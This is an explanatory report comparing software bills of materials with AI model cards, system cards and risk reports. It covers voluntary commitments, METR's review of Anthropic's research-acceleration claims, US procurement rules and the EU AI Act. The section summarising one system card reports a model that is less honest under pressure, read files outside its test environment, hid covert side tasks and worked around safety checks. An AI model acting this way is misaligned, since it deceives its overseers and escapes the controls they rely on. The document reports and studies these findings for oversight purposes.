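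More SBOMs will not necessarily mean better ones. In ENISA's survey, 36% of large organisations regarded SBOMs as a "mandatory burden", and a company that sees them this way has little reason to do more than produce a file that officials would accept. Of all respondents, 62% found it very or extremely hard to make an SBOM complete. When ENISA asked what guidance would help, the most common request, from 31%, was for a definition of a "good enough" SBOM.

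Wang and colleagues propose stricter, machine-checkable rules for the main fields, and tools that compare their findings with outside sources instead of relying on a project's own files. Australia's cybersecurity agency, ASD's ACSC (2026), published the 2026 minimum elements jointly with CISA and expects them to improve data quality. However, the minimum elements set no limit on how many components a tool may miss.

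A buyer could set that standard itself. The hospital, for example, could scan WardPlan with a second tool and ask Alder to explain every difference between the two lists. Such tools agree on about a tenth of what they find, so Alder would have to explain a large number of differences, many of them caused by the second tool's mistakes.

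## What AI developers publish voluntarily, and how good it is

The hospital can scan WardPlan with a second tool, but a reader who doubts a system card usually has no comparable check to run. That reader depends largely on which tests the developer chose and how much it published about them, and until recently developers made both choices alone.

### From two pages to two hundred

The short record that Mitchell and colleagues proposed suited chatbots less well than it suited a program that detects smiles, because people can ask a chatbot for almost anything. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it published a system card of about 60 pages on how people might misuse the model and what the company had done to prevent it. Outside experts had tested early versions, including a group now called METR, which checked whether the model could copy itself and gather resources without human help.

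In the technical report that accompanied the card, OpenAI declined to disclose GPT-4's size, the computing power used to train it, or how it assembled the training data, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". The longest cards have since grown mainly by describing models' behaviour in more detail. They still contain little about composition, which an SBOM would cover.

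Risk reports are newer than system cards, which each accompany one release. A risk report covers a company's models over a period and presents an argument about how likely they are to contribute to a catastrophe. Anthropic published a pilot report on the models it had deployed by summer 2025, to practice for obligations it might later adopt. METR (2025) reviewed the pilot after reading the redacted and unredacted drafts.

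By August 2026 these reports had become long and sometimes embarrassing for the company. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for that month has 186 pages. Constantin's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that Anthropic used it to disclose a gap in its own safeguards and to downgrade a verdict it had given in February. The gap had lasted eleven months before the company noticed it, according to rud.is's *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who had been sceptical of risk reports, credited the company in *Anthropic Risk Report* with revealing things it did not have to, but added a condition that applies to every voluntary report: "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it".

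### The promises of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made voluntary commitments to the White House, including a promise to publish a report on every significant new model more powerful than the best at that time. Each report would cover safety tests, serious limitations, effects on problems such as bias, and the results of adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Companies could leave out findings on dangerous capabilities if publishing them would be irresponsible.

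Sixteen companies, including Google, OpenAI and xAI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. They promised to explain publicly how they assess and manage severe risks, except where disclosure would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree out of proportion to the benefit to society. They would still share the withheld details with trusted parties such as their home governments.

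The Seoul signatories promised to publish their frameworks for managing severe risks by the next summit, in France in February 2025. But neither text set a deadline for reports on individual models, a format, or a penalty. NTIA's volunteers couldn't bind anyone either, but they agreed on seven fields, so a buyer could check an SBOM for them. Under the Seoul commitments, each company decides how much to publish and when the exception applies. Contracts and statutes have since made parts of this compulsory for some developers.

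### One card, part by part

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 is dated September 1. The two names refer to one model. Fable is for general use, and Mythos has looser safeguards for approved users, such as biologists. Anthropic upgraded both on November 9, according to its *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). The newer card's sections are in a very similar order.

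| Part of the September card | Pages | What Anthropic tested | A main finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risk | 31 | Help with chemical and biological weapons, automation of AI research, risk from misaligned behaviour | The model could meaningfully help someone with basic training make a known weapon |
| Cyber | 14 | Finding and exploiting software flaws | Its strongest model so far |
| Safeguards | 18 | Replies to harmful and harmless requests | Slightly more bad replies to single harmful requests than recent models |
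| Agentic safety | 13 | Misuse of the model as an agent, and hidden instructions in material it reads | Its most robust model so far on one outside test of hidden instructions |
| Alignment | 49 | Deception, cooperation with misuse, evasion of safeguards | Slightly worse than Claude Opus 5, better than Mythos 5 |
| Model welfare | 27 | The model's reports about its circumstances | Mildly positive |
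| Capabilities | 40 | Coding, science, office work and other tasks | Better than its predecessors on most tests |

Anthropic included many unfavourable results. The model is less honest under pressure than its recent predecessors. An outside tester saw it exploit a flaw to read files outside its test environment. It is also unusually good at completing covert side tasks undetected, which Anthropic takes as weak evidence that it may be harder to monitor.

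Some of the numbers are less informative than they seem. Anthropic writes that its internal monitoring caught the model working around safety checks in fewer than 0.01% of completions, but the executive summary does not give the total number of completions. If there were ten million, there could have been almost a thousand such cases.

The most important statements in the card are judgements. Anthropic rates the risk from automated AI research as low, partly because the model "remains well below the capability of our human researchers and engineers". It also judges that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new biological weapon, though it admits some uncertainty. The test results inform these ratings but don't determine them, so two careful readers could accept every result and still disagree about the risk.

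Anthropic withholds most information about what the model consists of. The card's section on training data and process is less than a page long. It describes a "proprietary mix" of public web pages, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models, but does not name the datasets or the other models, or give any amounts. If Alder Software added a rota assistant built on this model to WardPlan, and researchers later found planted material in a particular dataset, Alder could not tell from the card whether the assistant was affected.

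Anthropic ran most of the tests itself, although outside evaluators also contributed. It also corrects its cards. Two days after publishing the *System Card* (2026) for the previous models in June, it added a changelog listing several mistakes, including figures labelled with the wrong model's name. This is close to what CISA now asks of SBOM authors, which is to correct errors promptly and number each edition.

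### How much developers disclose

Few developers write anything this long. *Systematic Analysis of 32,111 AI Model Cards* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) is the largest study of ordinary model cards. It covers Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models, as it stood in 2022. Fewer than half of the models had a card, but the models with cards accounted for about 90% of downloads.

The researchers also checked which sections developers had filled in. About 74% of the cards described training, 17% covered limitations, 15% gave an evaluation and 2% mentioned environmental impact. Mitchell and colleagues had wanted the cards, above all, to tell buyers where a model fails, but most developers left that out. Training is easier to describe because developers already know what they did, whereas they have to investigate to find limitations.

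Liang and colleagues also wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had poor ones or none, and weekly downloads of those models tended to rise moderately afterwards. This suggests that a developer who wants users has some reason to write a good card. These figures are now dated, because Hugging Face has grown enormously since 2022. Most of its models also come from individuals and small teams, not from the companies that signed the White House commitments.

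For the Foundation Model Transparency Index, researchers at Stanford and other universities score large AI companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about how each company built its main model, what the model can do, and how people use it. A company gets a point for each item it discloses well enough. The third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies, and the average fell to 40 out of 100, from 58 the year before.

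IBM scored 95, far ahead of Anthropic with 46, Google with 41 and OpenAI with 35. xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney came last with 14 each. Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power, and what happens once people use their models. Part of the fall in scores is probably because the researchers added new questions and new companies to the index. But harder questions seem unlikely to fully explain why Meta's score fell from 60 to 31 and Mistral's from 55 to 18.

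The researchers suggest that the biggest developers score in the middle because a very low score would hurt their reputation and a very high one would gain them little. IBM may gain more from a high score because it sells mainly to businesses, whose lawyers ask where training data came from. A company earns a point on the index for disclosing something, but the scorers usually cannot tell whether it is true. Checking whether an SBOM's supplier field is filled in has the same limit.

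### Late and missing cards

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025, without a model card. TechCrunch's *Google is shipping Gemini models faster than its AI safety reports* (2025) quoted the company as saying that the release was "experimental" and that a card would follow when the model became generally available. Anyone could already use the model. Google published a short card on April 16, which outside experts told TechCrunch was sparse, and a much fuller technical report in June. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments, according to Time magazine. Google replied that it was keeping them. The commitments set no deadline for individual models, so both positions were arguable.

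OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, saying it was not a "frontier" model. This was consistent with the White House commitments, which covered only models more powerful than the existing best, but it also shows how much disclosure depends on who decides which models count as frontier.

xAI released Grok 4 on July 9, 2025, and called it the most intelligent model in the world, so it could hardly use the same excuse. It published no safety results with it. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called this "reckless", and Boaz Barak of OpenAI also criticised it. Both worked for competitors, though Marks conceded that other companies' records had flaws. An adviser to xAI said that the company had tested for dangerous capabilities. It released a model card on August 20, six weeks after the model.

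Google and xAI were both more punctual that November, publishing model cards with Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1 respectively. Public criticism may have helped, but lawmakers in California and the European Union had also acted by then, so the improvement is weak evidence that voluntary promises work. Delays matter most to users in the first weeks, when millions of people try a model and nobody outside the company knows what its testers found.

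### A standard for reporting tests

A card published on time can still be too vague to assess. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) addressed this in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. They consulted 23 experts from governments, universities, civil society and AI companies, and wrote a three-page template for developers to fill in.

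Suppose a developer reports that its model scored 60% on questions about fixing failed laboratory experiments. Under STREAM, it should also explain:

- how the skill relates to a real threat, with a sample question;
- how many questions there were and how the testers graded the answers;
- which version they tested, whether its safeguards were on, and how hard they tried to get its best performance;
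- how much the score varied between attempts;
- how people did on the same questions, and who those people were;
- what the developer concluded, and what result would have changed its mind.

The same 60% could be alarming if experts average 30% and the testers barely tried to improve the model's answers, or reassuring if students average 80%. The last item is the hardest for a developer to fudge, because it commits the company to a result that would have led it to call the model dangerous.

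By this standard, a missing card gets no credit, and Google's first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro would have scored poorly because it did not mention the company's own framework for severe risks. Anthropic's September card does better on several items. It specifies which configuration of the model each section covers and separates the biological tests by the threshold they relate to. In a test of influence campaigns, which STREAM does not cover, the model scored within the range for a higher risk tier. Anthropic candidly called the result inconclusive because the test had become too easy and used simulated people as targets, so the company still does not know whether the model belongs in that tier.

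STREAM improves how developers report a test, much as most of the new fields in CISA's 2026 minimum elements describe the SBOM itself. A developer could follow STREAM perfectly and still have run a poor test. STREAM also covers only chemistry and biology, so it did not help readers assess the most contested claim in Anthropic's August report, which was about the speed of the company's own research.

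### METR and the August risk report

Under a policy it revised in July 2026, Anthropic watches for the point at which AI dramatically speeds up AI development. As *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the test, Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI must be a plausible cause. If models help build their successors, each generation may arrive sooner, leaving less time to prepare safeguards.

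METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, had already found that the evidence in Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research (METR, 2026). It expected Anthropic to revise the public version. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* noted that the report relied substantially on evidence the public could not see, such as in-house tests and monitoring.

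In the public version of the August report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that a private version, which METR also read, was less definite. In it, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

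The public sentence was therefore defensible as a best guess, but it left out how close the guess was to the threshold and how unsure the company was. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 5, 2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

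METR could make this comparison because it had unusual access. From August 12 to October 29, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, but it used Anthropic's models for free during the work. Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself, so it relied on Anthropic's measurements of them.

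METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day, gives the team's own estimate. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. They guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up.

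The main public evidence is an index that combines many tests into one score. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before. The statistical range is 1.5 to 2.8, but it covers only uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. On this evidence alone, the speed-up could still be modest.

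METR had stronger evidence that it could not publish, because Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public. METR reports that Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR had negotiated the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Even so, some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they concealed, and METR admitted that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

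A lighter METR review two weeks earlier, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), had no redactions. But it was based only on Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have vetoed its publication. Readers learned more from the November assessment, even though most of the best evidence was missing. The number of redactions is therefore a poor measure of openness, because reviewers who see more confidential information have more to leave out.

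### Reasons for withholding detail

Anthropic told METR that its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". According to Brinsa, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees the company's safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could help other laboratories move faster. He also wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

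The argument has some force. If faster AI development is dangerous, publishing a recipe for it would work against safety. Similarly, publishing a full list of questions and good answers from weapons tests might help an attacker. But the same secrecy protects Anthropic's lead over its competitors, so outsiders cannot tell which motive decided a given redaction. OpenAI had cited both motives in one sentence when it explained its secrecy about GPT-4.

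Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, would have liked fewer redactions but accepted them as a condition of getting the report. He also endorsed a suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full version. A subpoena would address the secrecy argument, since legislators could read the evidence without publishing it, and the Seoul signatories had already promised to share such details with trusted parties. Brinsa objects to the delay. METR finished its fieldwork a week before it published, but its findings about the July models reached the public almost four months after the fact, and such a delay matters more when the research cycle is faster.

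METR's table of redacted evidence serves a similar purpose to CISA's 2026 rule that SBOM authors should distinguish what they do not know from what they are keeping confidential. Most system cards have no such table. A reader of the September card cannot tell whether Anthropic left out the names of its datasets for legal, commercial or safety reasons.

Anthropic was more forthcoming with investors. As it prepared to sell shares to the public, it warned in a securities filing in early November that it might "imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration, as Cotra noted. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, concluded from METR's findings that Anthropic seemed to have crossed that threshold already. Companies can be liable to investors for misleading statements in securities filings, but there was no penalty for breaking the promises made in Washington and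 Seoul.

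## Model and system cards as a condition of US government contracts

A company can face penalties for breaking a contract, but not for breaking the voluntary promises that AI developers made in 2023 and 2024. Since December 2025, US agencies have had to ask for a model, system or data card whenever they buy a large language model (LLM), an AI model that writes text in reply to prompts. The White House introduced this rule to keep political bias out of government chatbots, not to make AI safer.

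### An order about bias

On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which sets two "Unbiased AI Principles" for the LLMs that agencies buy. The first, truth-seeking, requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully and indicate uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory. The second, ideological neutrality, requires that a model not slant its answers toward a dogma, and that its developer not deliberately build in partisan judgments unless users ask for them or can readily see them.

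The order required OMB to write instructions for agencies, which it did on December 11 in memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). The memorandum requires agencies to make compliance with the two principles a term of every new solicitation or order for an LLM. Where practicable, agencies should also add this term to existing contracts, at the latest before extending them.

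M-26-04 applies to almost the whole executive branch and to any LLM an agency buys, for any purpose. It exempts national security systems, models that agencies obtain under a free open-source licence, and AI that contractors use incidentally for their own administration.

The requirement also covers a model built into another product. Suppose Alder Software adds a rota assistant, built on another company's LLM, to WardPlan. If a hospital using WardPlan belongs to the Department of Veterans Affairs, the department must ask Alder for information about how the LLM was developed and how it operates. The department would not have to ask about a chatbot that Alder's staff use to draft invoices.

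### Four items for every model

Agencies must request four items from anyone offering an LLM:

- **An acceptable use policy**, in which the developer distinguishes appropriate from inappropriate uses.
- **"Model, System, and/or Data Cards"**, in which the developer summarises the essential information about the product.
- **Resources for users**, such as tutorials or developer guides.
- **A way to give feedback** on answers that violate the two principles. A general email inbox is enough.

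Vought wrote that cards often include a summary of the training process, the risks the developer identified and what it did about them, and benchmark scores. M-26-04 does not require these or any other fields, specify a file format, or give a test for whether a card is accurate or complete. The "and/or" lets a vendor supply just one type of card, and Vought noted that few vendors produce all three. Anthropic's long September system card would satisfy the request, but a one-page card that leaves out the model's limitations might too.

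An agency can still reject a poor card, because it must obtain enough information to decide whether the model complies with the principles. But the principles concern truthfulness and neutrality, so a card could omit all testing of whether the model can help with biological weapons and still give the agency enough information.

SBOMs already had official minimum contents when OMB first told agencies they could require them, but M-26-04 included no instruction to define a model or system card. It provided only for sample contract terms from the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing agency, to be made available to agencies in a shared repository once ready.

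It also does little to keep cards up to date. Vought referred agencies to M-25-22, OMB's April 2025 memorandum on buying AI, and said they should consider requiring new disclosures when a vendor adds AI features or components to an LLM under contract. If an agency's contract doesn't require them, the agency may be left with a card for a model the developer has since replaced.

### When an agency wants more

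M-26-04 has an optional second tier for agencies that need more information, for instance because the public will use the model. An agency can ask for:

- what the developer did in training that affects accuracy, which outputs its filters block, and how it uses adversarial testing to find bias;
- the system prompt, meaning the standing instructions that a model receives before a user types anything;
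- the results and methods of the developer's own bias tests, such as asking matched questions about opposing political positions;
- any training that took place abroad, and any changes the developer made to comply with another government's rules;
- tools that let the agency adjust the model or compare its answers with those of other models.

Under the STREAM standard, cards should describe test methods, which many omit, so a reader could learn much more from this tier than from the minimum. But Vought told agencies to concentrate on actions directly relevant to the two principles. He made one exception, which is that an agency may use the disclosures more broadly when it compares bids, as long as the solicitation includes relevant criteria. Veterans Affairs could therefore announce that it would favour bidders whose cards reported thorough safety testing, though it isn't required to.

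Disclosure is harder when agencies buy LLMs through a reseller or as part of another company's product, as they often do. Vought acknowledged that what such a vendor can disclose depends on how willing the developer is to cooperate. Alder may have only the developer's public card. The 2021 minimum elements dealt with a similar gap by having SBOM authors mark where their knowledge stopped, but M-26-04 only tells agencies to consider these "nuances".

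The developer's card may not describe Alder's assistant well, because Alder can change the model's behaviour with its own instructions, filters or further training. An agency can ask Alder to disclose these changes, but only under the optional tier.

Vought also advised agencies to avoid, where practicable, forcing vendors to reveal sensitive technical data such as model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A purchasing officer would learn little about political bias from the weights, and a leak could let others run the model. But weights are his only example, and a vendor could argue that its datasets or test questions are just as sensitive.

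### Payment, termination and expiry

Vought told agencies to identify the relevant requirements as "material to eligibility and payment under the contract". Contractors' lawyers had read similar words in the proposed 2023 acquisition rule as a warning about the False Claims Act, but their stated purpose in M-26-04 is to support ending a contract for default if a vendor refuses to correct a violation.

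The False Claims Act could still apply to a vendor that knowingly supplied a false card, but knowledge would be hard to prove if Alder had merely passed on the model developer's card.

M-26-04 expires after two years, on December 11, 2027, unless OMB's director decides otherwise. Coincidentally, the European Union's SBOM requirement begins the same day. OMB may not have much evidence by then on whether the cards were useful, because the memorandum does not require agencies to report how many they received or rejected. The 2023 memorandum on software attestations at least required agencies to count plans, extensions and waivers.

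### What the Department of Energy asks for

Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing policies. The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a letter to its contracting officers, followed on May 8. It includes a clause for the officers to insert in contracts, which requires contractors to provide "Transparency Artifacts" and maintain them throughout the contract at no extra cost.

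The clause is much more specific than M-26-04. It requires contractors to document a system's capabilities, intended uses, limitations and known risks, and its data "where reasonably knowable". Most of this belongs in a model card of the kind Mitchell and colleagues proposed, though the clause does not use the terms "model card" or "system card". Contractors must also document how the system is known to fail and the subjects on which its answers are less reliable.

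They must give advance written notice of material changes to the model's architecture, training data or safety policies if these are likely to affect its accuracy, neutrality or safety. This partly fixes the problem of outdated cards. On request, they must also describe their adversarial testing and provide the methods and results of their evaluations. Although the clause is called "Ensuring Unbiased AI Principles", a purchasing officer could learn a good deal about safety from these documents.

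The department did ask for a "data card", but it meant a description of data handling, privacy protections and security controls. M-26-04 had used the term for a summary of data relating to the product. A developer could write two data cards, one about its training data and another about what happens to customers' prompts. Federal buyers will probably continue to encounter such differences until somebody defines the terms.

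If a contractor does not comply with the clause, the government sends a written notice and gives the contractor a set period to correct the problem. After that, the department can withhold payment, suspend parts of the system, record the failure in the contractor's performance history, or use its other contractual remedies, including termination. The contractor must also include the clause in subcontracts at every level.

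However, the letter covers fewer purchases than M-26-04. It applies where AI is a "predominant function" of what the department is buying, so it would probably not cover WardPlan, in which the rota assistant is a minor feature. It also leaves out management and operating contracts, under which companies and universities run most of the department's national laboratories. The department explained that applying the policy to research was complicated and promised further guidance.

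### GSA's clause and the industry's objections

Many agencies buy through GSA's contracts, so GSA can spread a requirement further than a single department can. In March 2026, it released a draft clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), that mainly concerned government data. For example, the clause would have barred contractors from training models on that data for other customers. It would also have required them to use only American AI systems.

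The draft also required contractors to provide "existing commercial documentation" on request, including "system cards or equivalent documentation". Contractors would have had to disclose known biases and limitations, and how they tested for violations of the two principles. The government would have kept these documents confidential unless the law required otherwise. Because GSA asked for existing documents, a contractor could presumably have handed over a card the developer had already published.

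In M-26-04, OMB wanted agencies to collect each developer's acceptable use policy, but GSA's draft barred a system from refusing a government request because of its provider's "discretionary policies". An agency could therefore have collected a policy that the system was not allowed to enforce against it. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) notes that the draft followed the government's "very public breakup with Anthropic". The timing suggests, but does not prove, that the two are connected.

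GSA extended the comment period to April 3. Later that month, the law firm Bradley (2026) told contractors that the debate over the clause was "largely over" and that they should prepare to accept it. But GSA published a revised draft on June 17 and took comments until August 3 (GSA, *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology*, 2026).

The revision responded to complaints about the clause's scope and practicality, according to the law firm PilieroMazza, but it set more detailed duties for the contractors it still covered. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) lists several concessions, including a trade-secret exception to the documentation duties and a requirement that GSA give contractors written notice and a chance to fix problems before ending a contract for cause. The contractors' association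 PSC (2026) welcomed a narrower government licence and better protection of contractors' intellectual property.

Companies objected most strongly to being responsible for other companies' models. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026) explained in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* that the June duties would have applied to developers and service providers without government contracts. Nvidia pointed out that the publisher of an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, might never see government data. Palantir, which offers other companies' models on its platform, called it "irrational" to hold a platform responsible for models it does not control, and urged GSA to withdraw the rule. Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, counted more than 75 comments.

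These objections are reasonable, and they also apply to documents. Alder cannot truthfully describe how another company tested its model unless that company shares the information. But in the comments Will reported, companies complained about liability, neutrality and the disclosure of a model's intermediate steps, not about handing over system cards. Major developers already write cards for their launches, which may be why the request for them met so little resistance.

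GSA issued the final clause at the end of September. The table shows how the main terms changed.

| Subject | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it covers | AI that contractors provide or use under the contract | LLMs that process government data | LLM products the government buys, where the LLM is a material feature and handles government data |
| Documents | Existing documents on request, such as system cards | Documentation duties, with an exception for trade secrets | Documentation and testing methods on request |
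| Neutrality | Commercial efforts to follow both principles | Still refers to the principles | Reasonable efforts to prioritise accuracy and objectivity |
| Other companies | Contractor answers for every provider of the AI | Duties extend to developers, operators, integrators and service providers | Duties extend to subcontractors that handle government data |
| Cost of removing a system after termination | Contractor pays reasonable costs | Capped | Capped at 25% of the affected order |

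The clause no longer contains most of its earlier references to the "Unbiased AI Principles". "Hallelujah," said Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, who considers the requirement unworkable "both technically and contractually". But Will (2026), in *'Hallelujah'*, reports that contractors must still provide, on request, documentation and testing methods tied to the principles, which the clause no longer lists. A contractor would have to look up the executive order to find out what its documents should show.

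The final clause also keeps the government's right to run its own automated tests for bias, truthfulness, safety and "unsolicited ideological content". Agencies could compare the results with a developer's claims, which would provide some of the independent checking that system cards lack. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supported testing for bias but worried that officials could call any content they disliked "ideological". Under the March draft, the government would not have had to reveal its test methods. Secrecy makes it harder for developers to train a model to pass the tests, but it also limits their ability to dispute an unfair result.

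Contractors can use attestations from their subcontractors to show compliance, according to Wiley Rein's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). Alder might therefore rely on signed statements about work it cannot inspect, much as agencies did under the software rules that OMB withdrew in January.

The clause took effect on October 19, and GSA planned to add it to its main catalogue of pre-negotiated contracts on November 6. It is a "class deviation", which lets GSA depart from its own acquisition regulation before formally amending it. The deviation will remain policy until GSA rescinds it or writes it into the regulation after another round of public comment (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). For now, GSA could withdraw it almost as easily as OMB withdrew its memoranda.

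### Two memoranda, six weeks apart

In M-26-04, Vought required agencies to request one set of documents. Six weeks later, on January 23, 2026, he signed M-26-05, which let each agency decide whether to ask software producers for attestations or SBOMs. He made this change because he considered the old policy unproven and burdensome.

System cards were also unproven. M-26-04 cites no evidence that they help officials detect political bias, and much of a typical card covers other subjects, such as hacking or weapons. SBOMs had a better-defined purpose and an agreed minimum content. The obvious explanation is that governments demand documents that serve their current priorities, and notice the burden mainly when documents serve other people's priorities.

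M-26-04 offers some support for this. Its optional tier covers foreign training and changes made to satisfy foreign regulators, but does not mention tests of whether a model can help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. A government worried mainly about catastrophic risks would surely have put those tests near the top of the list.

But Vought's signature on both memoranda is weak evidence of his own views. Trump's order required OMB to issue the AI guidance. Biden's 2021 order, still in force, also told OMB to act on software security, but it came from a previous president of the other party. Vought may simply have been carrying out Trump's policy and undoing Biden's. If so, the two memoranda are better evidence about a change of administration than about documents.

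The burden on companies may also explain part of the difference. Major AI developers already have cards, and relatively few companies develop the LLMs that agencies buy. Attestations covered far more companies and exposed the people who signed them to legal risk. An official who sincerely disliked paperwork could ask for the cards and drop the attestations without being inconsistent.

The contrast is also smaller than it first appears, because the policy Vought withdrew had never required agencies to collect SBOMs. And two memoranda from one administration are weak evidence for a general claim about how governments behave, particularly since the same administration kept the FDA's guidance on SBOMs for medical devices.

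The Department of Energy's letter will stay in force until the department cancels or replaces it, even if OMB lets M-26-04 expire in December 2027. In that case, the department's contracting officers would keep asking for documentation of known risks and failures after the government-wide rule against biased AI had lapsed.

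## Laws that require AI developers to document safety

M-26-04 affects only developers whose models US agencies buy. The European Union, California and New York have passed laws that apply regardless of the customer. All three drew heavily on documents that large developers already published, but changed who receives these documents, when they are due and the possible penalty for a false one.

### The EU AI Act

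The EU's AI Act of 2024 covers "general-purpose AI models", which can perform a wide range of tasks and be built into other companies' products. In July 2025 the European Commission suggested a rule of thumb: a model is general-purpose if it can generate text, speech, images or video and its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations. The Act's duties for developers of these models have applied to new models since August 2, 2025, and older ones must comply by August 2, 2027.

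Article 53 of the act requires three main documents:

- **Technical documentation for regulators.** It covers the model's design and size, the origin of its training data, the computing power and energy used, and test results. The developer hands it over when the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement unit, or a national authority asks.
- **Information for companies that build on the model.** It must let them understand what the model can and cannot do, and it includes the model's size and the type and origin of its training data.
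- **A public summary of the training content.** The Commission's template asks for the names of large public datasets and the internet domains that supplied the most material.

Much of this resembles the model card that Mitchell and colleagues proposed, with a regulator added as a reader. The second document would help Alder Software if it sold WardPlan's rota assistant in Europe. Under the US purchasing rules, Alder might have only the developer's public card. In Europe, the developer must give Alder much more, including the kind of facts that OpenAI declined to publish about GPT-4. The developer can still protect its trade secrets and does not have to make these facts public.

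Developers that release a model under a free and open-source licence, with its weights and basic details public, are exempt from the first two documents. They lose the exemption if the model poses "systemic risk", which the act presumes once training has taken more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers of any model that poses systemic risk must also test it adversarially, assess and reduce the risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents.

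### The Code of Practice

The act doesn't specify how developers should do most of this. Thirteen independent experts, with comments from more than a thousand participants, wrote a Code of Practice that fills in the details, and the Commission published it in July 2025. The process resembled NTIA's, except that companies already knew a law would apply to them regardless of the result. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign has to show the AI Office that it complies in some other way.

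The Code's Model Documentation Form combines the information for regulators and for companies such as Alder in one document and marks who should receive each item. Signatories keep old versions for ten years and normally answer a customer's request for more information within 14 days. The Code only encourages them to consider publishing the documentation.

For models with systemic risk, the Code adds two documents. One is a framework for managing severe risks, which companies had promised in Seoul. The other is a safety and security model report, which covers much the same ground as the risk sections of a system card. In the report, the developer explains why it considers the risk acceptable, describes its tests and safeguards, and attaches any reports by outside evaluators. The report must also include at least five randomly chosen examples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant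 test. These examples let the AI Office check whether the testers marked the answers sensibly, which it could not tell from a score alone.

The developer normally sends the report to the AI Office before release. For its most capable models, it sends an update at least every six months, even if nothing has gone wrong. Outsiders may never read the report, because signatories need to publish summaries only where this would help others assess or reduce the risk. The EU report should still be fuller than a voluntary system card, which is public but may leave out whatever the company prefers not to disclose.

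The Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also fine developers for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to a formal request for information, and it can restrict or recall a model. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the act, postponed the separate duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), but it did not change the dates for general-purpose models.

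### California's SB 53

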